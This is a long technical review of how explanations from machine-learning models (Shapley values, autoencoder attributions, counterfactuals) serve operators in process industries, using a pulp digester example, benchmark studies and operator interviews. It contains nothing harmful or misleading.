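# Explaining predictions to machine operators in industrial process control: what operators need and whether explanations improve their decisions

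## Operators, their decisions and the kinds of explanation

Process control keeps a running plant or machine within set limits of temperature, pressure, flow, speed and product quality. Automatic controllers do most of this from second to second. The operator is whoever monitors the plant or machine and steps in to adjust it when the product drifts or something breaks. Process engineers, maintenance technicians and data scientists deal with the same equipment, but mostly with its longer-term problems. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, notes that plants run through the night because stopping them is expensive, and that night-shift operators carry more responsibility because fewer engineers are on site.

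Operators increasingly work with decision aids, software that gives them predictions, diagnoses or recommendations. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence), Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) list common uses: flagging an abnormal state, tracing a fault, forecasting an event such as foaming, or estimating a quantity that no instrument can measure continuously. Many decision aids are machine-learning models, fitted to years of plant data, that output a number or a warning without a reason. Broadly, an explanation is any information given with a prediction about how certain it is, what it is based on, what caused the predicted state or what would change it.

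Which kind of explanation helps an operator act correctly? Does an explanation lead the operator to follow the software more often, less often or more selectively?

### The operator's task

In a continuous process such as pulping, oil refining or power generation, material flows through closed vessels day and night. The operator usually sits in a control room and sees the plant as numbers, trend curves and alarms. The operator monitors the process, notices a deviation, looks for its cause, chooses an adjustment, waits for the effect and returns to monitoring. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2019), a literature review that compares operators' jobs, gives an average of five or six interventions an hour, each lasting one to four minutes. Operators are also busy between interventions, because they have to work out whether a reading that signals trouble in normal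 running is harmless during maintenance.

Choosing the adjustment can be hard even when the cause is clear. Müller and Oehm give the example of a noisy pump in which the operator suspects cavitation, where gas bubbles form because the pressure falls too low and then collapse against the metal. Raising the level in the reactor upstream would increase the pressure, if the reactor has room. Slowing the pump would also work but would reduce output. Changing the mix of inflows might stop the noise but ruin the product. The right remedy depends on whether the customer's order is urgent and how sensitive the chemical is.

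On a discrete line, machines form, fill, wrap or pack separate items such as yoghurt cups, biscuits or moulded parts. The operator stands beside the machine and can see most faults directly. The steps are the same but the pace is faster. Some confectionery plants turn out 138,000 pieces an hour, and dairy packaging machines early in their life averaged 4.5 minutes between faults. Adjustments take effect almost at once. On a bread slicer, for example, a change in the feed rate alters the thickness of the next slice.

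At that pace, operators often skip the search for a cause. Müller and Oehm describe a line where trays of yoghurt kept falling off a conveyor. The operators cleared up and restarted, and seven minutes later it happened again. At the shift change, a colleague who knew the problem wiped the belt with a wet sponge, which stopped the fault for the whole shift. Cardboard dust had made the belt slippery, so trays that should have turned 90 degrees turned slightly less and tipped over further on. No sensor measured dust, so a program using only the line's sensor data would probably have missed the cause too. Researchers had studied packaging operators far less than control-room operators, and Müller and Oehm call the packaging half of their comparison somewhat speculative because much of it comes from informal observation and talks with experts.

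### Delay, linked variables and time pressure

Continuous plants respond slowly. INFORMS (2005), the professional society for operations research, described pulp bleaching as a process of about nine hours, in which up to five hours can pass between adding a chemical and measuring the result. Mills measured some properties only every 30 minutes. An operator who changes the dose at noon may not learn until five o'clock whether it was right, and all the pulp that enters in the meantime gets the same dose. An operator who adds more at two o'clock, before seeing the result, may have overdosed the pulp by evening. Operators in such plants therefore have to act on what they expect to happen, which is why forecasts are useful.

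The variables are also linked. Adding solvent to a reactor thins the liquid, as the operator may have intended, but it can also cause cavitation in a pump downstream. In *Design of an Ecological Visual Analytics Interface for Operators of Time-Constant Processes*, Zohrevandi, Brorsson and colleagues (2023) report that a slight adjustment in pulp production can considerably change the efficiency of the whole system, so operators try to predict the consequences before they adjust anything. Linked variables also make diagnosis harder. When six variables change at almost the same time, the first to show a change may be the cause, or may simply have the fastest sensor.

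Müller and Oehm rate time pressure as high on discrete lines and usually unimportant in process plants, whereas Kotriwala and colleagues write that plant operators must typically respond quickly. But Müller and Oehm compare control-room operators with packaging workers, while Kotriwala and colleagues compare them with engineers, who can take longer over a problem of quality or efficiency. Time pressure within a process plant also varies. When a single failure pushes neighbouring equipment out of its normal range, the warnings multiply. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear power station can change the status of 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can process. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision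 Making*, argue that such overload makes operators rely more on cognitive biases.

An explanation therefore has to fit the time the operator has. In *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, a position paper written with a maker of aerospace parts, Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023) conclude that a machine operator needs the shortest explanation that still lets them catch an obvious mistake by the model in one process step. A control-room operator with four hours before the product goes out of range has time to read more.

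### A running case: the pulp digester

A digester is a vessel in which a mill cooks wood chips with chemicals. The cooking dissolves lignin, which binds the wood fibres together. Kappa measures how much lignin remains. If kappa is too high, the pulp needs more bleaching chemicals later, and if it is too low, the cook has probably damaged the fibres.

Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, studied this job at two Swedish plants. They give the ideal Kappa as 30 and set the acceptable range in their prototype display at 27 to 32. When the process becomes unstable, operators have to judge whether Kappa will stay in range and, if not, which setting to change. They plot the related variables over as much as the last eight hours and look for one that has moved. If nothing stands out, they search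 back weeks, months or even a year for a similar episode to see what worked then.

Suppose a model forecasts that Kappa will be 34 in four hours. The table defines five forms of explanation and gives an invented message for each.

| Form | Definition | What the operator might read |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood information | A stated probability, or graded level of certainty, that a predicted fault is real | "The chance that Kappa will leave the range 27 to 32 is 80 percent." |
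| Feature importance | Scores for how much each sensor or input contributed to the model's output | "Cooking temperature contributed 40 percent to this forecast, recent Kappa readings 35 percent and chip feed rate 25 percent." |
| Root-cause diagnosis | A statement of which physical fault produced the observed symptoms | "A sticking steam valve is keeping the cooking zone too cold." |
| Counterfactual example | A case, changed or taken from history, in which the predicted outcome would have been different | "On 12 March the readings were similar, but the cooking temperature was 3 degrees higher and Kappa stayed at 30." |
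| Adjustment advice | A recommendation to change a particular setting, by how much and under which conditions | "Raise the cooking temperature by 3 degrees now, provided the chip feed rate stays as it is." |

These messages could all be true at once and still lead the operator to do different things. After reading the diagnosis, the operator would ask a colleague in the plant to look at the valve. The advice would lead the operator to raise the temperature setting, which may do nothing if the valve is stuck. The likelihood message doesn't suggest an action, but it can help the operator decide whether to act now or take another sample first.

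AFRY, an engineering consultancy, already markets a Kappa tool that gives operators a "recipe" for how much to adjust other variables to reach the desired state.

### Explaining the model and explaining the process

Feature importance and a root-cause diagnosis can look much alike on a screen, since both may name the cooking temperature. But feature importance explains why the model forecast 34, while a root-cause diagnosis explains why Kappa is rising in the process itself.

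A model can rely heavily on a variable that does not cause the outcome it predicts. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed feature scores to control-room operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill. Operators who knew little about AI commonly assumed that high-scoring inputs were causes, and those at the mill were puzzled that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. Recent Kappa readings help predict the next ones because Kappa changes slowly, but Kappa does not cause itself, and operators cannot set it directly. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project, attributes this confusion to the method, because feature importance is often based on correlations while operators think about causal relationships between process variables.

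Operators can still use explanations of the model. Kotriwala and colleagues propose that an explanation should let a person check that the output is correct and choose the right action. They presented this as a thesis that still needed evidence, but it is a good way to sort the five forms. If the scores show that the forecast depends mostly on a temperature sensor that the operator knows to be faulty, the operator has a good reason to ignore the forecast. A root-cause diagnosis computed from the same sensor would only have made the error more convincing. Once the operator accepts the forecast, though, the scores are of little further use. The operator then needs to know what is wrong in the digester or which setting to change.

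Likelihood information also concerns the model, since it indicates how far to trust the forecast. Adjustment advice concerns the process and needs stronger support than a forecast, because the advised change has to alter the real Kappa, while a forecast only has to be accurate. Counterfactual examples can describe either the model or the process. If software alters the current readings until the forecast drops back to 30, the result describes the model, and the digester may behave differently. A case from the mill's own records shows what the digester did, but the chips on 12 March may have differed in ways that no sensor recorded, so the extra 3 degrees may not be why Kappa stayed at 30.

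### Reliance, trust and situation awareness

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel et al., 2023) describes a pulp mill where operators receive recommended actions that they may accept or reject. Reliance means acting on a decision aid's output, while trust is an attitude towards the aid. The two usually go together, but not always. An operator who distrusts the Kappa forecast may still follow it at the end of a long shift because checking takes effort, and one who trusts it may wait because a laboratory result is due in ten minutes.

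Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Kotriwala and colleagues point to the familiar case of operators who lose confidence in model-predictive control (software that computes control moves from a model of the process) and switch it off, which can lead to under-reliance. A few of the operators whom Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues interviewed believed that the forecasting model could act on the process by itself. An operator who believes this might over-rely on the model by waiting for a correction that it cannot make.

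Operators can rely more on forecasts and still make fewer correct decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts are right. Without explanations, an operator follows 70 of the right forecasts and 10 of the wrong ones. The operator also correctly rejects the other 10 wrong forecasts, which makes 80 correct decisions. With an explanation that makes every forecast look more convincing, the operator follows 76 of the right forecasts and 18 of the wrong ones. Reliance rises from 80 forecasts to 94, but correct decisions fall from 80 to 78. Researchers who counted only how often operators followed the software would conclude that the explanation helped. The example also counts all errors equally, although they are seldom equally serious. A needless adjustment can disturb a stable digester for hours, and a missed deviation can spoil hours of pulp.

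Situation awareness is knowing the present state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. A digester operator, for example, might know that Kappa is 31, that the cook is running cold, and that Kappa will pass 32 this afternoon without a change. An operator can follow good advice without knowing any of this, but will need to know it when the advice is wrong.

### What studies measure

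The most direct measure is correct action, meaning whether the participant chose the right adjustment or named the right fault. Scoring it requires knowing the right answer, which is rarely possible in a working plant. The effect of an adjustment appears hours later, mixed with the effects of new chips and other people's changes. Experimenters who want to score decisions therefore tend to use simulators or simplified laboratory tasks, where they introduce the fault themselves.

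Response time is easy to record, but its importance depends on the process. A thirty-second delay matters far more on a packaging line than in a cook that lasts hours. Some experimenters also insert wrong advice and count how often participants detect it, which is the most direct test of over-reliance. Without such trials, an operator who follows all advice can score the same as one who judges it well.

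Workload is harder to measure. Many researchers use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, object that such surveys interrupt the task and depend on distorted memories of it. They also object to using completion times and error rates instead, because these also vary for reasons unrelated to mental strain.

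Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The guidebook of the EXPLAIN Project reprints a common instrument, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "The explanation was useful", on a five-point scale. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues combined satisfaction ratings with a test of forward simulatability, which measures whether a person can predict what the model will output. A high score on that test is evidence that the operator understands the model, but it doesn't show whether the operator would have chosen the right cooking temperature.

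## How explanations of a process prediction are computed

A model that forecasts Kappa can contain thousands of fitted weights, which mean nothing to an operator. Developers therefore add a second program that computes an explanation, often by varying the model's inputs and recording how its output changes. Three methods matter most here. Shapley values divide a forecast into contributions from each input. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, shows which sensors depart from their usual pattern. Counterfactual searches look for a case in which the forecast would have been acceptable. All three use the model or past data, without a physical description of the plant.

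### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one contributed. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, applied it to a neural network that predicts whether a toolmaker's parts will pass inspection. Here the players are the network's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the current prediction and the average one. Each input receives a share of that difference, and the shares add up to the total.

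To work out the shares, a program starts with every input at its normal value and switches the inputs one by one to their present values. It records how far the prediction moves at each switch. The movement can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the program repeats the exercise for every possible order and averages the results. In symbols, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

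Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include i. The number of inputs in S is |S|, and v(S) is the prediction when those inputs have their present values and all others have normal ones. If the inputs switch from normal to present values one at a time, the first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those in S switch before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i then switches.

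Suppose a simple model forecasts Kappa as 30 + 0.5a − 0.25b, where a is the last Kappa reading's deviation from normal and b is the deviation of the alkali charge, the dose of cooking chemical. With both inputs at normal, the forecast would be 30. Today a is +4 and b is −4, so the forecast is 30 + 2 + 1 = 33. Changing only a from normal to today's value gives 32, and changing only b gives 31. Whichever input changes first, a adds 2 and b adds 1, so these are their Shapley values. A bar chart would show the last Kappa reading contributing 67 percent of the forecast's deviation from 30 and the alkali charge contributing 33 percent.

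The longer bar represents pulp that the digester has already cooked, so the operator can't change it. The operator can adjust the alkali charge. Raising the charge by 4 units, back to normal, would bring the forecast down to 32, the top of the acceptable range. Lowering the forecast to 30 with alkali alone would take an increase of 12 units. The chart shows neither of these increases. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (Sofianidis, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) recommends that explanations meant to support decisions or actions give information about inputs that the user can act on. Here that would mean making the alkali bar more prominent than its score warrants.

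The order of switching matters when inputs interact. Suppose low alkali does more harm when Kappa is already high, so the model has an extra term, −0.125ab. Today this term adds 2, which raises the forecast to 35. Switching a first adds 2 and switching it second adds 4, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The same averaging gives b a value of 2. With 52 inputs, an exact calculation would need more than two million billion groups for each score, so developers use software such as SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which offers several ways to approximate the result.

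Integrated gradients is a related method that avoids the groups altogether. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their present values and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the model, x the present state and x′ the baseline. On both versions of the digester model, this method gives the same scores as the Shapley calculation, although the two can differ on more complicated models. Bhakte, Pakkiriswamy and Srinivasan (2022), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based Approach*, used the normal state of a simulated chemical plant as the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the scores. If the mill had run with the alkali charge 4 units low all month and someone took that month as the baseline, the alkali charge would score zero.

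Linked variables cause a further problem. Suppose steam flow and cooking temperature always rise together. Resetting one to normal while leaving the other high creates a combination that the digester never produces and that is absent from the model's training data. The model's output for it may be meaningless, yet it goes into the score. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, compare two ways of choosing the replacement value. Marginal attribution, the usual way, draws it from all normal operation. Conditional attribution draws it only from normal periods when the other sensors had readings similar to their current ones. The researchers prove a limit on how far the two scores can differ. The limit is zero for a sensor that is independent of the others and can be large for one that moves with them.

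In tests that included a water-treatment benchmark with 51 sensors, the conditional method identified the root-cause sensors more accurately than existing methods. However, it depends on finding a normal period that resembles the present one, and such a period may not exist after a severe fault has disturbed most of the plant.

### Sensor contributions from an autoencoder

A forecasting model needs a target such as Kappa. To monitor hundreds of sensors for anomalies in general, developers often use an autoencoder, because it does not need labelled faults. The network compresses the sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers, then rebuilds the readings from them. Developers train it only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal states well and abnormal ones badly. The difference between an actual reading and its rebuilt value is the reconstruction error. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected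 by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), the anomaly score is the sum of the squared errors over all inputs.

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, built a dashboard on this principle for the LEAG power station at Boxberg in Germany. They had ten years of data from a 900-megawatt unit. The operator picks a plant area, such as the coal-grinding system, and sees a histogram of anomaly scores over time. After the operator selects an anomaly, the software adds up each sensor's error over that period and shows each sensor's share of the total in a ring chart. A sensor with a large share suggests where a field operator should look first.

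The errors of all the sensors together form a pattern, which Dix and colleagues compare to a fingerprint. They trained a clustering program to sort past anomalies into groups with similar patterns. When the operator selects an anomaly, the dashboard highlights others from the same group. If an inspection two weeks ago traced a similar pattern to a clogged roller mill, the operator has a good first guess at the cause, though it may be wrong because two different faults can disturb the same sensors in similar proportions. Dix and colleagues also regard their choice of clustering method as provisional.

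Raw errors are hard to compare between sensors because some readings are always noisier than others. In *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019), the program divides each sensor's error by the level that error exceeds only 0.1 percent of the time in healthy operation. Without such a correction, a noisy flow meter might rank first on the chart in every anomaly.

A fault can also spread error over healthy sensors, because the network rebuilds each reading from a summary of all of them. If three thermometers on one pipe normally agree, the simplest autoencoder would reduce their readings to the average and return that average three times. If the first thermometer drifts to 86 degrees while the other two correctly show 80, the average is 82. The errors are 4, −2 and −2, and their squares are 16, 4 and 4, so the two healthy thermometers account for a third of the anomaly score. With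 only two thermometers, the healthy one would account for half.

Engineers call this smearing, and *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) describes it as a problem for any method that locates sensor faults from such errors. One remedy is to calculate how much of the total error the program would remove by correcting a single sensor as well as possible. Correcting the first thermometer removes the whole 24, while correcting either of the others removes at most 6. According to *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022), this kind of score never ranks a healthy sensor above the faulty one when exactly one sensor has failed, whereas plain errors can. That guarantee applies to linear methods and doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

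*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* proposes another remedy, applying Shapley values to the rebuilt readings. The second thermometer's rebuilt value is 2 degrees too high, and the calculation attributes all 2 degrees to the first thermometer.

A method named ARCANA goes further and searches for the few corrections that would make the whole set of readings look normal. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses it to analyse faults in heating networks. The search minimises

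(1 − α) × ½ × (remaining squared error) + α × (total size of the corrections)

With α set at 0.8, large or numerous corrections are heavily penalized, so most sensors keep their readings. The program then reports the three sensors with the largest corrections as candidate causes. The method assumes that a fault disturbs only a few sensors.

That assumption suits a broken thermometer better than a blocked pipe. A blocked pipe changes temperatures, flows and pressures, and the automatic controllers move valves in response. The errors on these sensors reflect real changes in the process, so correcting for smearing will not remove them.

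Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS means industrial control systems), measured how much this matters. They used 156 cases from two water plants and a simulated chemical plant. In each case, someone had deliberately falsified one sensor or actuator signal, so the origin of the anomaly was known. Their neural networks forecast the plant's next state and were not autoencoders, but the ranking by error works the same way. The falsified signal had the largest error in only 24 to 39 percent of the anomalies that the networks detected, and one of the ten largest in 66 to 72 percent.

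Timing explains part of this result. In one case from a water plant, an attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, and the plant shut down its reverse-osmosis stage in response. The falsified sensor's error was too small to trigger an alarm, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had drifted. SHAP and similar methods did better than ranking by error when Fung and colleagues applied them to a window that started exactly when the anomaly did, but an operator at a live plant doesn't know when an anomaly began.

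### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example shows the operator a better state to compare with the present one, which bar charts and error shares do not. There are several ways to find such an example.

Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, developed CoMTE, a method for explaining models that sort records from many sensors into classes, such as normal and faulty. The program first searches past records of the desired class for ones that resemble the current record. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024), which uses the same method, describes speeding up this search with a separate index, called a k-d tree, for each class. The program then replaces sensor histories in the current record with those from a past record, one sensor at a time, until the model's classification changes, aiming to replace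 as few as possible. The explanation consists of the sensors whose histories it replaced.

In the digester example, suppose a past shift had a last Kappa reading 1 above normal and an alkali charge 2 below normal. Copying only the Kappa reading brings the forecast to 31.5, inside the range of 27 to 32, while copying only the alkali charge leaves it outside, at 32.5. CoMTE would therefore select the Kappa reading, and the operator would again have nothing to adjust.

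CoMTE replaces whole sensor histories or long segments of them. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) reports that it identifies the relevant variables but gives only coarse information about timing. A record that combines sensor data from two different days may also describe a state that the plant could never be in. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing methods for data from several sensors often produce invalid, implausible or unintuitive counterfactuals.

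ForecastCF, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, handles forecasts and does not search past records. The user sets an upper and a lower bound for the forecast. The program calculates how the forecast would respond to a small change in each past value, shifts the values slightly to bring the forecast closer to the bounds, and repeats this until the forecast lies between them. Wang and colleagues designed it for a single series, so if applied to Kappa alone, it could only produce a different history of Kappa readings, which no operator can change. A later paper, *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025), addresses the harder case of several series and outside influences.

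For their pulp-mill prototype, Zhang and colleagues combined CoMTE's search of past records with ForecastCF's target band. The band stays the same for the whole forecast period. Among past cases whose Kappa lies in the band, the program finds the five closest to the present one and plots them beside the current forecast. The operator can select one and compare its sensor readings with the current ones. The forecasting model itself produces the importance scores on the same screen, along with each forecast.

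Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this search does not find the smallest sufficient change. The nearest past case might differ from today in cooking temperature, chip feed rate and alkali charge all at once, even if raising the alkali charge by 4 units would have brought the forecast into range. The operator has to work out which differences mattered. But all five cases really happened, so none is an impossible combination of conditions. The search also resembles what the mill's operators already do by hand when they look back through months of trends.

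The Boxberg dashboard needs no search, because it plots the autoencoder's rebuilt values as the normal trend next to the sensor's actual trend. Dix and colleagues point out that this rebuilt trend need not be a counterfactual in the usual sense, which is the smallest change that would turn the model's output from anomaly to normal. Smearing can also distort the rebuilt trend. In the thermometer example, the normal trend for the two healthy instruments would be 82 degrees, so they would wrongly appear to read too low.

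The comparison can still be useful when the fault is simple. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a case from industrial data in which one signal went flat while another, normally correlated with it, kept moving. The counterfactual showed how the flat signal should have moved, so someone who knew the equipment could easily conclude that its sensor had broken.

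Developers can also restrict the search to changes that an operator could make. *Domain-Knowledge-Driven Explainable Product Quality Prediction* (Bos, 2022) did this for a soft-drinks bottling machine whose bottles varied too much in carbon dioxide. The search respects limits on the process variables and favours changes that take less time. A second model then forecasts how the machine would move towards the suggested state, so the output comes close to advice on how to adjust the machine.

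### Why a high score is not a cause

All of these calculations describe a model or a set of records, and the records include the corrections people made while controlling the plant.

Suppose that some deliveries of wood chips are harder to cook and that no sensor measures this. A very hard delivery would raise Kappa from 30 to 34, so the operators add 8 units of alkali, which lowers it to 32. A moderately hard delivery would raise Kappa from 30 to 32, so they add 4 units, which lowers it to 31. In the mill's records, each extra unit of alkali therefore goes with a Kappa value 0.25 higher, even though adding a unit to the digester lowers Kappa by 0.25.

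A model trained on alkali and Kappa from these records would forecast accurately as long as the operators kept their habits. On a day with 8 extra units of alkali, it would forecast a Kappa of 32, and alkali's Shapley value for that forecast would be +2, which is correct. A counterfactual search would show that the forecast falls to 30 with normal alkali. Past cases with normal alkali would also show a Kappa of 30, because the chips on those days were ordinary. An operator who took this as advice and cut the alkali by 8 units would raise Kappa to 34.

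Better data would help only partly. A chip-quality sensor would let the model separate the effect of the wood from the effect of the alkali if operators had not always reacted to the same wood in the same way. If they had, wood quality and alkali charge would vary together, and the model could not separate their effects. A mill can prevent this by deliberately varying the alkali charge, but that puts product at risk.

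Automatic controllers create the same pattern, and they react far more often than people do. Mishra and colleagues write that methods that rank sensors by how far they deviate often fall into a "symptom-as-cause" trap. For example, a valve that a controller has opened wide to counter a disturbance deviates strongly, so it ranks high.

### Tests on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Researchers most often test fault explanations on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The usual version has 52 variables and 20 faults that the researcher can switch on.

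In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on one highly accurate fault classifier. They averaged each variable's scores over the first 100 samples after a fault began. The two methods identified the same variables for most faults but differed on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. They discuss two faults in detail, both of which the classifier recognised with 99 percent accuracy. The table lists the variables with the highest normalised scores.

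| Fault | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 11: cooling water reaches the reactor at a varying temperature | Reactor cooling water valve (5.0), reactor temperature (4.3), temperature of the water leaving the reactor (2.1) | Reactor temperature (5.7), reactor cooling water valve (4.0), temperature of the water leaving the reactor (0.7) |
| 8: the composition of a feed stream varies | Temperature of the water leaving the reactor (6.4), reactor cooling water valve (1.6) | Compressor work (5.0), temperature of the water leaving the separator (2.3) |

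For fault 8, an operator would look at the reactor's cooling system or at the compressor and separator, depending on which method the developers chose. Gravanis and colleagues think SHAP may be more informative because the variables it highlighted strayed further from normal. They based this on plots and their knowledge of the process, and did not score either method against a known answer. A large deviation is also weak evidence of a cause, for the reasons just given.

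Even where the methods agree, they mostly identify the part of the plant that the fault disturbed. Fault 11 is caused by the temperature of the incoming cooling water, which none of the benchmark's variables measures, so the cause could not have received a score. The valve ranks high because the controller moves it to keep the reactor temperature steady. When the plant loses feed A, both methods identify the valve that regulates feed A. An operator who knows the plant could infer from this that the supply was lost, but a newcomer might first try to repair a working valve.

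Some researchers score explanations against a list of known root causes, but such lists can contain symptoms. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) reports that the variable with the highest SHAP value was the true root cause for faults 10 and 11. For fault 11, the listed cause is the reactor temperature, which changes because the cooling water varies. *ABIGX* (2023) lists three root variables for fault 14, a sticking cooling-water valve: the valve and two temperatures that change because it sticks. A high score on such a list is therefore stronger evidence that a method finds the right area than that it identifies the broken part.

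dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, tried to connect scores with causes directly. They ranked the 52 variables by SHAP and kept the top ten. A neural network that used only these ten was as accurate overall as one that used all 52, at 87 percent. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, rose from 65 to 71 percent. They then ran five algorithms that infer cause-and-effect diagrams from data. Two variables with high SHAP scores, the condenser's cooling water flow and the outflow from the stripper, were important in all five diagrams.

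dos Santos and colleagues take this as confirmation from two independent directions, but the algorithms saw only the ten variables that SHAP had already selected. A true cause outside the ten could not have appeared. The diagrams also rule out loops by construction, whereas a controlled plant is full of them: the reactor temperature moves the cooling valve, and the valve moves the temperature. At least one of the five algorithms assumes as well that no unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, which is false for fault 11. Because the benchmark is a simulator, researchers could check an arrow in such a diagram by changing one variable and watching whether the next one follows. dos Santos and colleagues inferred their diagrams from recorded data without that check.

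## What operators say they need: site visits, interviews and design workshops

Before building their pulp-mill prototype, Zhang and colleagues observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. They spent an hour with each operator during live shifts in autumn 2022 and spring 2023. One researcher asked questions while another took notes, and they recorded video and sound. This method, called contextual inquiry, can reveal habits that people would forget to mention in an interview away from their desks.

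### How operators search for a remedy

When Kappa drifted, the operators searched the last few hours of trends for a variable that had changed, and then older trends for a similar episode. They kept all the related variables on a single chart so that they could compare present and past values. They also searched old trends when nothing was wrong, to run the process better.

Old trends are useful to operators because they show an action together with its result. A trend might show, for example, that someone raised the cooking temperature in the morning and Kappa came down in the afternoon. The prototype's search for similar past cases doesn't quite reproduce this use of old trends, because it can return shifts when nobody had to adjust anything. An operator looking for a remedy needs a case that started as badly as today's and ended well.

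The visits also led to smaller design decisions. Operators steer towards a target Kappa value that changes, so the prototype lets them set the target range. It also lists every sensor the model uses. Most of the ten operators did not know how a machine-learning model produces its output. Zhang and colleagues saw this as another reason to show past cases, because earlier research had recommended counterfactual examples for people with little experience of AI.

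### A forecast that operators can edit

In *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025), twelve pulp operators helped design the display over three stages. Five gave interviews of 30 to 40 minutes in their control room, where the researchers asked how they correct one another, how they would like to correct software, and what they thought of an earlier explanation display whose feedback feature had failed. The operators wanted to deal with software briefly and frankly, much as they do with a colleague, but without having to be tactful. One thought it should reply to a correction with a question or another suggestion. They also said they would lose interest in giving feedback if they could not see that the software used it.

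In the second stage, six operators met the designers in pairs. The designers showed them how the display explained a Kappa forecast, asked how they would like to respond, and handed out printed sketches of feedback features that the operators could alter or throw away. The operators were lukewarm about a form for rating forecasts. One expected to tire of it because it brought no direct benefit, and another pointed out that only the AI would gain from it. They turned down a competitive points table because everyone in the control room was working towards the same goal, but they welcomed statistics on how much the model had improved.

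All three pairs liked one idea, which took shape in the first workshop. They wanted a forecast graph into which they could drag a planned adjustment, or a condition unknown to the model such as wetter wood chips, and see the forecast change. This would give operators a planning tool and developers a record of what was happening in the plant, which most of their training data lack. Three other operators then tried a clickable mock-up. They were generally positive, and one said that "today we guess a lot".

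An editable forecast is harder to get right than an ordinary one, because the model must predict the effects of the operator's changes. If a mill's operators add alkali whenever the wood is hard to cook, a model trained on the mill's records links extra alkali with higher Kappa. An operator who added alkali on the graph would then see the forecast rise, although extra alkali in the real digester would lower Kappa. An experienced operator would notice the mistake and might stop using the tool, while a newcomer might believe the forecast. The model in the study also forecasts only 90 minutes ahead, but Hashmati and colleagues write that adjustments typically take several hours to show in Kappa. For many adjustments, a correct graph would therefore show no change.

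The final design also lets operators respond more quickly, by marking a stretch of the forecast as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected. They can add a comment or drag in the sensors concerned, and colleagues can read earlier comments next to the relevant forecast. Hashmati and colleagues also recommend letting operators choose among several models, such as one that works better with moist chips, but they support this mainly by generalising from earlier research on trust.

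### Uncertainty in daily work

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) studied how operators cope when they don't know what will happen. They interviewed six operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill for 20 to 30 minutes each, and spent half a day with a seventh at a Södra Cell pulp mill. None of the six used a predictive system. Three of them had more than 20 years' experience, and two had between one and three years.

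Operators at Braviken regularly have to decide when to start bleaching before a change to a brighter grade. The mill's recipe for this is fixed, but the process varies. In a scenario that the thesis bases partly on the interviews, operators start earlier than necessary because bleaching too late costs far more than bleaching too early, which wastes an expensive chemical.

Experienced operators said they departed from the recipe when their own knowledge gave them reason to. Newer operators followed it, asked a colleague or called the shift leader. One said he felt safe doing so because his own head was not "on the line". An operator might rely on a software recommendation for the same reason, without believing it. In the later evaluation, several operators said they would use the system to justify and document their decisions.

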